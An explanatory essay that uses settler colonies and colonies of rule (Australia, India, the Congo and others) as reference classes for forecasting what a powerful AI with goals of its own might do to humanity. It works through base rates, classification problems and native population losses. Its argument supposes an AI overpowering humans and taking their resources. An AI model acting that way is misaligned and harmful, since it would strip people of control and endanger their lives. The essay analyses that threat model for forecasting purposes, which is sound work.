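# Settler colonies and colonies of rule as separate categories for forecasting AI outcomes

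## The two kinds of colony and the argument about AI

European states had two broad kinds of overseas colony. In settler colonies, large numbers of Europeans took the land and built their own society on it. In colonies of rule, a few officials, soldiers and traders governed a native population many times their number and lived off its taxes, trade and work. Native peoples fared very differently in the two. Some people who argue about what advanced AI might do to humanity cite colonial conquest as evidence, and what they can learn from it depends on which kind of colony they have in mind.

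### Australia and India

Britain's first colony in Australia began as a prison. The American colonies had taken British convicts until the Revolutionary War, and Britain then needed somewhere else to send them. In January 1788 a fleet landed 751 convicts and 252 marines and administrators at Sydney Cove. By 1868, according to the National Museum of Australia, Britain had shipped more than 162,000 convicts to the continent, and most of them stayed after serving their sentences.

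Free settlers came for land. Once colonists had crossed the Blue Mountains, inland from Sydney, wealthy incomers acquired huge tracts of pasture and the wool trade grew rapidly. The landowners were short of workers and got them from Britain. At first the government assigned them convicts. From the early 1830s it also helped poor migrants with the fare. By the end of that decade, according to the National Museum of Australia, the colonial governments were paying the whole passage out of land sales, generally at five shillings an acre. The scheme did not depend on the labor of the Aboriginal people who already lived there.

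The Australian National Maritime Museum counts nearly 200,000 free settlers and assisted migrants who had arrived in Australia by 1850. After gold was discovered, another 230,000 people came on assisted passages in the 1850s, and about as many paid their own way. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Historical population* (2024) puts the population in 1901 at 3.8 million, more than three-quarters of them Australian-born. That total leaves out Indigenous people, as official totals did until 1971. The Bureau separately estimates that there were about 93,000 Indigenous people in 1901, down from at least 315,000 before 1788. They were by then about one in forty of Australia's people.

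In India the British wanted revenue. The East India Company, a London trading corporation with its own army, beat a coalition of north Indian rulers in 1764. The next year the Mughal emperor made it the revenue collector of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, in return for an annual tribute that Banglapedia gives as 2.6 million rupees. Roy (2023) explains in *The Permanent Settlement and the Emergence of a British State* that land tax was the Company's main income, and that the Company wanted it to be larger and steadier so that it could pay a standing army. It was neither able nor willing to fight the zamindars, the rural magnates who had collected tax for earlier rulers, so in 1793 it gave them legal title to their estates, which they could sell, mortgage and pass on to their heirs. In exchange they owed the Company a sum fixed forever, at more than most of them could pay. The peasants who paid rent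 to the zamindars got no such title.

That bargain left Indians on the land. Kumar (2021) points out in *Colony and Empire, Colonialism and Imperialism* that the same was true of British India generally, where the rulers exploited labor and levied heavy land taxes, but most of the land stayed in native hands. Few of the British meant to settle. They came to do a job or make some money, usually sent their children to school in Britain, and expected to return there themselves.

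They were also few. In 1921, after more than 150 years of British rule, the census found 156,637 "Europeans and Allied Races" in British India, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1930), the record of the British parliament. Among the adults there were three men to every woman, which fits soldiers and officials on a posting better than families settling permanently. India as a whole had more than 318 million people, according to the People's Archive of Rural India's *Census of India, 1921; Volume I; Part I*, a digest of the census report. Even without the states under Indian princes, Europeans were fewer than one person in 1,500.

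Kumar quotes the French political thinker Alexis de Tocqueville, who wrote in 1841 that a conqueror can either govern the inhabitants of a country or replace them. The historian John Seeley divided the British Empire in much the same way in 1883. Australia is a standard example of a *settler colony*, where incomers came to stay and wanted the land for a society of their own. India is a standard example of a *colony of rule* (also called a franchise colony or an exploitation colony), where a small foreign minority governed a native majority for its labor, taxes or trade. Many colonies had features of both. The historian Christoph Marx, in *Settler Colonies*, counts Algeria, Kenya and South Africa as settler colonies, although the settlers there never became the majority and relied on African workers.

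### Reference classes and base rates

To estimate a probability from history, a forecaster has to pick past cases that resemble the current one. Those cases are the *reference class*, and the share of them that ended in a given way is the *base rate* for that outcome. If a town has flooded in five of the last fifty springs, those fifty springs are the reference class, the base rate of flooding is 10 percent, and 10 percent is a sensible first guess for next spring.

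AI forecasters already use the method on other questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes Davidson's 2021 framework, which uses base rates of technological development in general to estimate when AI will match human abilities. According to the review, the framework is mainly useful as a check on more detailed models, because those may all share the same mistakes.

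The philosopher Hans Reichenbach wrote in 1949 that an event can be put in many reference classes, "from which different probabilities will result" (quoted in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, 2026). Philosophers argue over whether one of those probabilities is the true one, but a forecaster has the more practical problem of choosing a class and defending the choice.

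Pooling the two kinds of colony can produce a misleading base rate. Suppose a historian lists twenty colonies. In ten of them the colonizers wanted land, and they replaced the native people in nine. In the other ten they wanted taxes and labor, and they replaced the native people in only one. The base rate of replacement for the whole list is 50 percent, but the rate is 90 percent in the first group and 10 percent in the second.

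The pooled figure also depends on something irrelevant. Write *w* for the share of land-seeking colonies on the list. Then

pooled rate = *w* × 90% + (1 − *w*) × 10%

With ten colonies of each sort, *w* is one half and the pooled rate is 50 percent. If the historian adds twenty more tax-and-labor colonies with the same record as the first ten, *w* falls to one quarter and the pooled rate to 30 percent, even though neither sort of colonizer behaved any differently. In the real record, *w* reflects which territories European governments happened to seize and historians to write about. It is hard to see why a forecast about AI should depend on *w*.

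But splitting the list makes each rate less reliable, because it now rests on only ten cases. Moving a single colony from one group to the other can shift a rate by as much as ten percentage points. There is also no natural place to stop, since a forecaster could keep dividing by century, climate or crop until each group held one colony and the rates meant nothing. A split is worth making if the feature it is based on affected the outcome and the forecaster can tell which group the new case belongs to.

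### The argument in steps

The argument that the settler colonies are the right comparison for AI works only if both of those things are true. The full argument is as follows.

1. Where colonizers wanted a people's labor, taxes or trade, that people mostly survived as the majority in its own country.
2. Where colonizers wanted only a people's land, incomers mostly replaced that people.
3. What the colonizers wanted was a large part of the reason for this difference.
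4. A powerful AI pursuing ends of its own would want resources and would have no need of human labor.
5. So the record of the settler colonies is a better guide to how such an AI would treat human beings than the record of the colonies of rule, or of the two pooled.

Premises 1 and 2 are historical. Someone can check them by listing colonies, sorting them and counting, and the word "mostly" allows for exceptions. But the sorting can easily bias the count by accident. If a historian classes a colony as "settler" because its native people vanished, premise 2 comes out true by definition. Premise 1 has the same weakness, since the usual description of a colony of rule includes a native majority. That majority has to be the one the colonizers found when they arrived, not the one that remained at the end. This matters for Spanish America, where the crown put whole villages under the control of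 individual conquerors through an institution called the encomienda, and disease killed native people on a vast scale. A count that includes only places where the natives were still numerous at the end would leave out the worst cases in which colonizers had wanted workers.

Premise 3 is a causal claim, and counting alone will not establish it. Marx asserts that settlers in Africa did not wage genocidal campaigns against Africans because they needed them as workers, whereas elsewhere the conflict was over land and settlers drove the natives out or to extinction. (German South-West Africa, where German forces set out to destroy the Herero in 1904, is an obvious exception.) But in the same article Marx gives a rival explanation, that settlers never became the majority in the Cape Colony because the Xhosa and other African peoples did not die of European diseases as Aboriginal Australians and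 Native Americans did. Both may be partly right, but how much weight each deserves matters a great deal here, because if disease caused most of the deaths, we can infer much less from what an AI wants about what it would do.

Premise 4 is about AI, so colonial records can't provide evidence for it. It also combines two claims. The first is that machines could do whatever work the AI needed, so it would gain nothing by keeping people alive as workers. The second is that the resources it wanted would include the ones people live on, such as farmland, water and energy. Someone could accept the first claim and doubt the second. Settlers who wanted good pasture usually found people already living on it, but a very capable AI might find what it needs in places where nobody lives.

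The premise also assumes an AI that has its own goals and enough power to pursue them against human resistance. The history of colonies cannot help predict whether anyone will ever build one. Any list of colonies includes only places where the outsiders had already won and leaves out failed expeditions, so it cannot be used to estimate how often the weaker side keeps the stronger one out.

The conclusion, statement 5, only compares the two records as guides to AI outcomes. It could be correct even if an AI differs from a settler, such as a sheep farmer in New South Wales, in so many ways that neither record is much of a guide. A forecaster would then know only which of two poor sources to prefer.

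### Three outcomes

"Survived" and "replaced" describe what happened to a people too vaguely for forecasting, so a forecaster should distinguish three outcomes.

The mildest is *loss of self-rule*, in which outsiders take over the decisions that a people used to make for itself. Peoples in both kinds of colony generally lost self-rule, including Bengalis and Aboriginal Australians, since a territory counts as a colony only if outsiders took control of it. If the only question is whether humans would stay in charge after a more powerful party had overcome them, the answer is no with either reference class, so the choice between them makes no difference.

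The second outcome is *severe population loss*, in which a people falls to a fraction of its former size. A people can lose its majority to immigration without shrinking, or shrink severely and still outnumber the newcomers. So premises 1 and 2, which concern majorities, do not show how many people died.

*Extinction*, the third, means that nobody is left. Even in settler colonies it was much rarer than the word "replaced" suggests. Marx gives two examples, the Beothuk of Newfoundland, who died out in the 1820s, and the Tasmanians. The Tasmanian example needs qualifying, because the Australian Bureau of Statistics reports 157 Indigenous people in Tasmania in 1901 and more than 15,000 in 1996, though a good deal of that increase came from people's growing readiness to identify as Indigenous. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006), Patrick Wolfe, whose "logic of elimination"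 is the best-known theory of settler colonies, likewise holds that settler colonies always tend to eliminate native societies but do not always commit genocide.

People who fear advanced AI are often thinking of the extinction of the whole human species. Settler colonies replaced many peoples, but few of those peoples died out, and when one did, the rest of humanity survived. Someone who reads "replaced" as "extinct" will greatly overestimate how often settler colonies led to extinction.

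## Where to draw the line between the categories

Historians have sorted colonies by four tests: what the colonizers wanted, what share of the population they made up, who governed, and what happened to the native people. Around 1900, Australia and India fell into different categories by all four. Many other colonies switch categories depending on the test, and moving a colony from one category to the other can change the base rates for both.

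### Four tests

Sorting by aims means asking whether the colonizers came for land to live on or for the natives' labor, taxes and trade. This test suits the argument about AI best, since premise 3 is about aims. It is also the hardest to apply, because historians have to infer aims from charters, letters, land grants and conduct, which often conflict.

Population share is easier to measure, but the category it gives a colony depends on the date. Just after the fleet of 1788 landed, roughly one person in 300 on the continent was a colonist, so by that measure New South Wales began as a colony of rule. By 1901 almost everyone was an immigrant or descended from immigrants.

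The settlers' share of the population can also rise without anyone arriving. If 10,000 settlers live among 90,000 natives and an epidemic kills 85,000 of the natives, the settlers go from a tenth of the population to two-thirds. A historian who then classifies the place as a settler colony is recording the effect of the epidemic.

The line also depends on who counts as a settler. As Schayegh explains in *Settler colonial studies* (2024), a critical history of the field, Wolfe counted everyone who was not native, including enslaved Africans, because their presence was part of how natives lost their land. Lorenzo Veracini, the field's other leading theorist, treats people such as enslaved Africans as a third group, neither native nor settler. On a Caribbean sugar island where a few Europeans held thousands of Africans in slavery, settlers were almost the whole population by Wolfe's definition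 but a tiny minority by Veracini's.

Sorting by power means asking whether the newcomers governed themselves or officials sent from Europe governed the place. The classicist Gilbert Murray came close to this distinction in 1900, when he said, in a remark Kumar quotes, that Britain held empire over India and the Sudan but not over Canada or Australia. By this test South Africa after 1910 belongs with Australia, because its white population ran the government, but sorting by population share would separate the two. One argument for the test is that who governed could affect how native people fared. According to Schayegh, British abolitionists and evangelicals pressed for a more humane colonization of Australia in the 1830s and 1840s. Settlers with their own parliament would have been freer to ignore them.

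The last and simplest test is the eventual result. A place was a settler colony if incomers replaced the natives. This test is useless for forecasting because it makes premise 2 true by definition. Definitions that are supposed to rest on one of the other three tests also tend to include it.

### Land, labor and the logic of elimination

Wolfe set out the most influential version of the aims test in a 1999 book, *Settler Colonialism and the Transformation of Anthropology*. Its central claim is that colonizers founded settler colonies mainly to take land, rather than to profit from native labor. In a 2009 interview (The Pinky Show, 2024), Wolfe contrasted this with slavery. Slave owners need the bodies of the people they enslave and go to considerable lengths to keep them alive, whereas settlers value natives only for their land, which both groups want and cannot both have.

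Wolfe calls the resulting drive the *logic of elimination*, and it covers anything that removes natives as owners of the land. Killing is the most obvious means. In Wolfe's account of Australia, missions and reserves then gathered in the people who had survived the frontier, which freed the rest of the country for settlers whether or not the missionaries meant well. In the twentieth century, officials took children of mixed descent from their Aboriginal families to have them grow up as part of white society. Because elimination can take such different forms, Wolfe distinguished it from genocide, though he thought the two overlapped substantially. In the 2006 article, he adds that settler colonialism, besides breaking up native societies, builds a new one on the land it has taken.

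In his most quoted phrase, Wolfe calls invasion "a structure not an event". On this view, invasion continues after the shooting stops because the settlers' descendants still have to hold the land against people with an older claim to it. This may describe Australia well, but it makes outcomes hard to count. If elimination never ends, there is no natural date on which to score it, and the result depends on the date chosen. Australia's Indigenous population was shrinking in 1880 and growing in 1980.

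Wolfe's idea is also too broad. In 1992 the High Court of Australia recognized that some Aboriginal people still held title to their land, and legislation followed the next year. According to Schayegh, Wolfe argued that this tied Aboriginal people more tightly into a settler structure. If massacre, child removal and the recognition of land rights all fit the theory, it is hard to think of a policy that would count against it. A forecaster can still use Wolfe's claim about motives, but can't infer from "eliminated" in his sense how many people died, moved or remained.

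Wolfe's *Land, Labor, and Difference* (2001), the part of his work that bears most directly on motives, compares African Americans, Native Americans, Afro-Brazilians and Aboriginal Australians. It connects the racial categories that colonizers applied to each people with the use they made of its land or labor. In the United States, the child of an enslaved woman was a slave, which gave slave owners more workers, and the law later came to treat even remote African ancestry as making a person Black. Native Americans' descendants from mixed marriages, by contrast, were no longer counted as Indian, which left fewer people with a claim to land.

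Wolfe's favorite example, which he discusses in The Pinky Show interview, is a 1924 Virginia law. It classed anyone with even one distant African ancestor as Black, but still counted white people with a little Native ancestry as white. The exception is named after Pocahontas, the Native woman who married the English colonist John Rolfe in 1614. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because prominent white Virginia families claimed descent from the couple and had an obvious interest in the wording.

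The population figures are better evidence. In *The Settler Complex* (2013), Wolfe notes that the enslaved population of the United States kept growing after the country stopped importing slaves in 1808. Owners preserved slaves, "albeit not kindly", because they were valuable property. In the same period, the government uprooted some 70,000 Choctaws, Creeks, Cherokees, Seminoles and Chickasaws from the Southeast, and owners put hundreds of thousands of enslaved people to work on cotton land there.

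This comparison is in one respect more informative than comparing Australia with India, because the rulers, the period and much of the territory are the same, while white Americans wanted different things from the two peoples. Disease is still a problem for the comparison. As Wolfe notes, Africans had lived with Europe's diseases for centuries, and Native Americans had not. One can accept the contrast between land and labor without accepting Wolfe's whole theory. *Land, Labour, and Group Formation* (1990) had already drawn it for a different purpose, to explain why a common racial identity formed early among African Americans and only recently among Native Americans.

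Wolfe classifies colonies partly by population and economics, not strictly by the colonizers' aims. In the interview he says French Algeria and British Rhodesia were not settler colonies, because the colonizers there were minorities and depended completely on native labor. Yet the French settlers in Algeria wanted land, and after a revolt in 1871 the authorities began expropriating the best of it for them, eventually more than a third of the total. If a historian excludes such colonies because the settlers never managed to do without the natives, the remaining cases will make land-hungry settlers look more dangerous to natives than they generally were.

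### Sharper separations and longer lists

Veracini goes further than Wolfe, describing colonialism and settler colonialism as "in some ways antithetical". A colony of rule perpetuates an unequal relationship between colonizers and natives, so it needs both groups. Settlers reproduce their own society, which they can do without natives, and Veracini holds that in time they want independence from the mother country as well. But he concedes, in a passage that Schayegh quotes, that the two forms are "intertwined in any actual situation", because the determination to exploit native people is always mixed with a wish to displace them.

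That concession matters more to a forecaster than to a theorist. Veracini can analyze two forms of domination separately even if no country ever had only one of them. But a forecaster who wants to know what share of settler colonies had a given outcome has to put each country, or at least each region, in one category. If every case is mixed, somebody has to judge which form predominated in each.

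Older writers divided the subject differently, partly because they were asking different questions. In *Colonies* (1976), Moses Finley, a historian of antiquity, wanted to make "colony" a technical term. He defined it as a place where people emigrated and settled, on land taken from others, while remaining dependent on the country they had left. This definition excludes British India, where hardly anyone settled, along with medieval Genoa's trading stations around the eastern Mediterranean and most of the African territory that European powers seized in the late nineteenth century. It also excludes nearly all the cities that Greeks founded from the Black Sea to Marseilles, which had plenty of settlers but were independent from the start.

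Finley's rule would distort a count of what happened to native peoples. It excludes the American West, because by then the settlers belonged to an independent country that was expanding overland. A historian using it would stop counting in the United States at the Revolution and miss the expulsion of the Cherokees. This probably would not have bothered Finley, who says in the same essay that a typology cannot be correct or incorrect, only more or less useful for its purpose. His purpose was to study how home countries gained power and profit from emigrants who remained under their control. Someone studying what land-seeking settlers did to the people in their way has little reason to exclude those settlers once they became independent of Britain.

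Other typologies include India. The historian Jürgen Osterhammel defines a colony as "a new political organization created by invasion", as quoted by the University of Zurich, and the invasion may involve conquest, settlement or both. His book *Colonialism* groups colonies into three kinds by the colonizers' intentions: colonies exploited for raw materials, land and labor; colonies for settlement; and colonies that served as military installations. The German term for the first kind is *Beherrschungskolonie*, a colony of domination, which is close to what "colony of rule" means here. A forecaster with only two categories would have to put a naval base in one that doesn't fit or leave it out.

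In 1965 D. K. Fieldhouse, a historian of European empires, used four categories, which *White settler society* (Moran 2008) lists as occupation, mixed settlement, plantation and pure settlement. Occupation colonies were in the more densely populated and organized societies of Africa and Southeast Asia, where Europeans extracted labor and goods and then sold their own surplus products. "Mixed settlement" roughly corresponds to a *mixed colony*, where settlers took land but also depended on native labor. The places Europeans ruled without settling were mostly densely populated already, so comparing Fieldhouse's categories means comparing dense native societies with sparse ones, as well as different colonial aims.

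The American historian George Fredrickson later adopted Fieldhouse's four categories. In his version of pure settlement, the settlers exterminated the natives or pushed them aside and built an economy on white labor. This is a fair summary of what happened in Australia, but using it to decide which colonies belong on a list puts the outcome into the definition.

The historian Nancy Shoemaker gives the longest list, in an essay in the American Historical Association's magazine (2015). While studying Native American whalers, she found that many places had experienced colonialism without an influx of foreign settlers. She names twelve forms of colonialism, distinguished mainly by what the colonizers wanted, and says there are probably more. Some, such as the missionary and romantic forms, are unlikely to help forecast AI outcomes. Three are more relevant because the colonizers wanted a place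 or a thing and had no plan to build a society there.

In *extractive* colonialism, the colonizers want one raw material, such as beaver fur, gold, guano or sandalwood. They may destroy or push out the inhabitants to reach it, but more often they depend on them for diplomacy, labor and local knowledge. In *transport* colonialism, they want a harbor, a coaling station, an airstrip or a canal, which need not displace anyone, though it changes local life considerably. In what Shoemaker calls *not-in-my-backyard* colonialism, they want a distant place for convicts or dangerous experiments. The United States moved Marshall Islanders off their land to test atomic weapons, with no intention of settling Americans there.

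The extractive cases belong with neither Australia nor India, because the colonizers did not want the land for a society of their own and were not mainly trying to govern a native majority for its taxes. These cases matter for forecasting AI outcomes because an AI seeking metals or electricity might have no interest in founding a society like New South Wales. If a forecaster files them under "settler" because the colonizers wanted resources, or under "rule" because natives did some of the work, the mistake will be hard to detect in the final percentages. It is safer to keep them as a third group, even a small one.

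*Planter* colonialism, another form on Shoemaker's list, is also hard to classify. The owners of sugar or cotton estates wanted land and needed many workers. The native population could not meet that demand, so the owners imported slaves or indentured laborers and had no special reason to keep the natives. Premise 1 is about colonizers who wanted a particular people's work, so a historian who codes a planter colony simply as "wanted labor" will not be testing that premise.

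### Definitions that settle the answer in advance

Schayegh's main objection to the field is that it defines settler colonies too narrowly. According to Schayegh, its scholars have in principle recognized a settler colony only where the settlers eventually became the majority and won independence. Only the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and arguably Israel meet that definition. Most historians also include places where a settler minority enjoyed privileges over everyone else. Schayegh calls the narrower definition teleological because it identifies settler colonies by how they ended up. Settlers in Algeria and Angola worked, lived and pursued political goals much as Australians and Canadians did before independence, but the theory has little place for them because they failed to keep their countries.

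Suppose a historian has a list of twenty imaginary colonies. In ten of them the colonizers arrived wanting land, and in the other ten they wanted labor and taxes. This is what happened to the native peoples:

| What the colonizers wanted at the start | Incomers replaced the natives | Natives stayed the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 6 | 4 |
| Labor and taxes | 1 | 9 |

When the historian sorts colonies by their aims, settlers replaced the natives in six of the ten land-seeking colonies (60 percent) and one of the ten labor colonies (10 percent). If the historian instead counts a place as a settler colony only when settlers replaced the natives, the four land-seeking colonies where this did not happen move to the colonies of rule, and the one labor colony where the natives lost their majority moves to the settler colonies. The replacement rate is then seven out of seven for settler colonies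 and zero out of thirteen for colonies of rule. The difference grows from 50 percentage points to 100 only because the colonies were reclassified.

The second method would give a rate of 100 percent whatever the settlers had done. If the land-seekers had replaced the natives in only one of their ten colonies, the rate would still be 100 percent, this time from two colonies. It therefore contains no information about how settlers behave. In this example, the useful figure for predicting how an AI that wanted land would behave is 60 percent, which depends on keeping the four failures on the list.

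A forecaster who sensibly defines settler colonies by their aims may still draw a biased list of cases from the literature, because most of it is about settlers who succeeded. Schayegh counted 243 articles in the field's main journal between 2011 and 2021. About 84 percent were on one or more of the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Palestine/Israel, while nine were on French Algeria.

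Wolfe and Veracini can reasonably reply to some of this that they wanted to explain the situation of native peoples in countries the settlers never left, so it made sense to study those countries. By Finley's standard the category is useful for that question, but it is misleading when used to estimate how often settlers succeed. Even for the field's own purposes, though, Schayegh raises a thought experiment that is hard to answer. If natives one day became the majority again in Australia or Canada, the country would no longer be a proper example of a settler colony under a definition based on outcomes, even though nothing its founders did would have changed.

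Schayegh also doubts that exploiting native people and eliminating them are separate approaches. In the Congo Free State, the private property of King Leopold II of Belgium from 1885 to 1908, managers used extreme violence to make people work, and several hundred thousand or even millions of them died. Colonial governments did have an interest in keeping workers alive, and Schayegh cites campaigns against sleeping sickness as an example. But in Schayegh's view, workers whom a company can work to death and replace are as dispensable as people living on land that settlers want to farm. Marxist critics of Wolfe also question the distinction, arguing that settler colonies exploited natives too and sometimes moved from one approach to the other.

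A forecaster can accept most of this and still keep the two categories apart. Schayegh allows that violence may have shaped the average native's life more under settler colonialism, and denies only that every settler colony was worse than every other colony. The categories can overlap a lot and still have base rates of 60 and 10 percent. The Congo is a reason not to assume that people were safe wherever colonizers wanted their labor, but it doesn't show that the two rates are equal.

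One of Schayegh's comparisons also shows how much can depend on how one colony is classified. He compares the Herero of German South-West Africa with Indigenous peoples in Canada, as evidence that natives sometimes suffered more in a colony than in a settler colony. Yet Germany had encouraged farmers to settle in South-West Africa, and they were taking Herero land and cattle before the war of 1904. If colonies are classified by the settlers' share of the population, the genocide of the Herero counts against the claim that native peoples mostly survived in colonies of rule. Classifying them by the colonizers' aims puts South-West Africa at least partly among the colonies that sought land, and the genocide then supports the claim that native peoples mostly did not survive in those.

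### Sorting colonies by how they began

To avoid circularity, a historian should classify each colony using what was true near its beginning, and only then look up what happened to the native people. The historian would record what the founders were instructed to obtain, whether they brought families, whether they gave land to incomers, and where they expected to find workers. The historian should also record conditions, especially how many native people there were and how densely they lived, because these may explain the outcome better than the founders' aims. The cutoff should be the same for every colony, say the first ten years, and chosen before the historian sees the results. Ideally, a second person would classify the colonies from descriptions with the names removed, although anyone who knows the subject will still recognize some, such as Botany Bay.

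Botany Bay is the first difficulty. Britain's aim in 1788 was to get rid of convicts, and Shoemaker lists the colony under the not-in-my-backyard heading, next to nuclear testing. A strict ten-year cutoff would exclude the standard example of a settler colony from the category. Finley had warned against paying too much attention to initial motives, which he thought historians could usually disentangle only artificially and which "were never binding on successive generations".

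Colonizers' aims were often divided as well. In Hawaii in the 1820s, sandalwood traders, sailors and missionaries all wanted different things from the Hawaiians and quarreled bitterly about it. A generation or two later, the missionaries' descendants led the islands' shift to plantations. In Palestine before 1948, according to Schayegh, labor Zionist settlers criticized large growers in their own community for employing tens of thousands of Palestinians, who were cheaper than Jewish workers. In such places, the answer to what "the colonizers" wanted may depend on whether one goes by the most common aim or by the aims of the most influential people.

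The most serious problem is that colonizers changed what they wanted from natives, and the outcome for the natives can cause that change. In *The Settler Complex*, Wolfe says that colonists generally began by trying to get natives to work for them but soon gave up, outside a few industries such as Andean mining and Australian cattle. Natives could escape to people they knew in country they knew, and many died of imported diseases. Settlers then declared them lazy and unreliable. The same people could become satisfactory workers after being moved elsewhere, as Queensland planters found with laborers from Fiji. If Wolfe is right, a historian who looks only at the first few years will classify many future settler colonies as seeking labor. Twenty years later, so many native workers may have died that the colonizers no longer want native labor.

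Mexico changed in the opposite direction. Finley, following the historian François Chevalier, explains that the owners of large estates there spent most of the sixteenth century raising cattle and sheep because they were desperately short of labor, even though the country was suitable for sugar. Crop-growing made real progress only after the settlers won a long struggle with the Spanish authorities and reduced the Indians to debt-bound labor. So the same estates would look like a land grab in the earlier period and a system for exploiting workers in the later one.

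A historian can divide a colony's history into phases and classify each phase by the aim that dominated when it began. New South Wales would be a penal colony at first and a settler colony from the time sheep farmers spread inland. The historian would then compare the native population at the start and end of each phase, to avoid attributing deaths from an earlier epidemic to settlers who arrived after it. However, the phases of one colony are not independent, so counting three phases of Mexican history as three separate countries would make the rates look more reliable than they are.

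The other way is to take Veracini's concession literally and stop drawing a line. Each colony, or each phase, gets one score for how much the colonizers wanted the natives' land and another for how much they wanted the natives' labor. A mixed colony scores high on both, and a coaling station low on both. This avoids forcing Hawaii into a category, but historians have to make finer judgments from the same ambiguous letters and charters, and two of them may well score the same colony differently.

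Whichever method a forecaster uses, it takes little work to repeat the count under a second rule, such as one that moves the disputed colonies to the other group. If the rate of replacement among land-seekers is 60 percent under one reasonable rule and 85 percent under another, the forecast should give the whole range.

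## What happened to native populations in the clear cases

Some colonies are easy to classify. Mainland Australia, Tasmania, the United States, Canada and New Zealand are settler colonies by almost any test. British India, Dutch Java, British Nigeria and Leopold's Congo Free State are colonies of rule.

For the settler colonies, "contact" in the table below means roughly when Europeans began to arrive. For the colonies of rule, it means roughly when European control began, because Indians and Javanese had already traded with Europeans for centuries. The *population low point* is the smallest size a native population reached after contact. The percentage lost is the fall from contact to the low point, divided by the population at contact.

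| Place | Native population at contact | Low point | Percentage lost | Native share today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland Australia | 250,000–4.4 million | 80,000 (about 1930) | 68–98% | 3.8% |
| Tasmania | 3,000–12,000 | 157 (1901) | 95–99% | 5.4% |
| United States | 850,000–12 million | 237,000 (1900) | 72–98% | 1.1–2.9% |
| Canada | 220,000–2 million | 102,000 (1871) | 54–95% | 5% |
| New Zealand | 100,000–250,000 | 42,000 (1896) | 58–83% | 17.5% |
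| British India | 160–200 million (about 1800) | None below the starting figure | No lasting fall | Nearly all |
| Java | 4.6–10 million (about 1800–1815) | None below the starting figure | No lasting fall | Nearly all |
| Nigeria | About 16 million (1911) | None known, but early counts are poor | No known lasting fall | Nearly all |
| Congo Free State | 11–20 million (1885) | About 10 million (1920s) | 9–50% | Nearly all |

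Except for the date of the low point, the figures for mainland Australia cover the whole country, but Tasmania is too small to change them much. The low points are also rough, since officials often missed native people or deliberately left them out. But most of the uncertainty comes from the contact figures, because nobody took a census before the Europeans came.

### Where the contact figures come from

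In 1930 the anthropologist Alfred Radcliffe-Brown used reports from across Australia to estimate that 250,000 to 300,000 Aboriginal people lived there before colonization. Most of the reports dated from the late nineteenth century, after generations of disease and frontier killing, and Radcliffe-Brown warned that the total was probably too low. Later writers often repeated it without the warning. In the 1980s the economic historian Noel Butlin simulated the losses from disease and raised the estimate to about a million.

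Williams, Tobler and colleagues (2024), in *Large size of the Australian Indigenous population prior to its massive decline*, combined four modeled estimates without using the historical reports. One uses plant growth to estimate how many hunter-gatherers the land could have fed, up to 5.2 million. Another infers growth rates from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period and projects forward from a founding population of 1,000 to 2,000. The other two use DNA to infer the "effective" population, meaning the size of an idealized, randomly breeding population with the same genetic diversity. This is usually well below the number of people alive. The researchers drew 10,000 random values around each estimate, pooled them, and got a median of 2.51 million, with a 75 percent interval from 1.13 to 4.41 million.

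That median depends on which methods are included. One of the two genetic estimates ranges from about 23,000 people to 5.9 million, and the plant-growth figure is closer to an upper limit than a count. Williams and colleagues also defend their average density of 0.33 people per square kilometer by noting that observers recorded about 0.34 in Australia's temperate coastal regions. But much of the continent is desert, so an average that high implies that the coasts once held far more people than observers recorded, which is possible if most of them had already died. In July 2026 Live Science's *British vial of smallpox scabs triggered the devastating 1789 outbreak* reported that the same team was preparing another study, with an estimate of up to 3 million people.

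DNA is better evidence that a population declined than of its size before the decline. *Indigenous Australian genomes show deep structure and rich novel variation* infers a marked fall in effective population size over the past few hundred years, though the fall is less evident in Titjikala, one of the communities studied.

The choice of baseline changes the loss considerably. The low point of about 80,000 comes from L. R. Smith's 1980 review of census records. Smith put the population in 1788 at 314,500 and acknowledged that this was an underestimate. With that figure, the loss is

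(314,500 − 80,000) ÷ 314,500 = 75%

With the median from Williams and colleagues, it is

(2,510,000 − 80,000) ÷ 2,510,000 = 97%

The outcomes differ more than the two percentages make it seem. At its lowest, the population was a quarter of its original size in the first case and about one thirty-first in the second. It fell by 234,500 people in the first case and by 2.43 million in the second, roughly ten times as many.

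Tasmania has better records of its survivors than mainland Australia. Britain occupied the island in 1803, and between 1830 and 1842 officials moved most of the remaining Aboriginal people to camps on smaller islands. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart (2024), in *Estimating early contact-era populations for lutruwita (Tasmania)*, used records of arrivals and deaths, added people who had never surrendered and women living with seal hunters, and counted at least 311 people alive in January 1831. In their simplest model, infertility from venereal disease, respiratory infections and the loss of hunting grounds and coasts reduced the population to 8.08 percent of its original size by 1830, which puts the original population at about 3,850. Allowing for scabies and for people missing from the records takes the estimate as high as 12,106.

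A forecaster can't use those totals to calculate how much of the Tasmanian population had been lost by 1831, because Byard and Maxwell-Stewart had to assume that percentage to get the totals. An estimate made another way is a safer starting point. In 1974 the archaeologist Rhys Jones found evidence of at least 53 bands, added more for districts the British had settled early, and assumed about 50 people in each. That gave a population of 3,000 to 5,000, which had fallen by 90 to 94 percent by 1831. The decline continued from 1832 to 1841, when the main camp recorded 161 deaths and only seven births of children who lived to their first birthday, according to Byard and Maxwell-Stewart.

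Circular estimates are also a problem in North America. Mann (2000), in *Democracy and Ethnic War*, says that most scholars put the native population of what is now the United States at 6 to 12 million before contact, and calculates a loss of more than 95 percent by 1900. Some of the highest estimates came from the anthropologist Henry Dobyns, who in 1966 took the native population north of Mexico at its lowest point and multiplied it by 20 or 25, assuming that populations there had generally shrunk by that factor. A loss of 95 percent calculated from such a total only restates his assumption.

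The low estimates come from adding up separate estimates for each people. The ethnologist James Mooney, whose figures appeared in 1928, got about 850,000 for the United States and 220,000 for Canada. Mooney often relied on early written reports, but epidemics may have arrived before the people who wrote them. In 1988 Douglas Ubelaker used the same method with newer regional studies and got about 1.9 million for everything north of Mexico. Even Mooney's figure implies that the native population of the United States fell by 72 percent.

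In 1996, a Canadian royal commission on Aboriginal peoples adopted an estimate of about 500,000 for the native population at European contact, while noting estimates of up to 2 million. It put the 1871 population at 102,000, a decline of about 80 percent from the 500,000 estimate.

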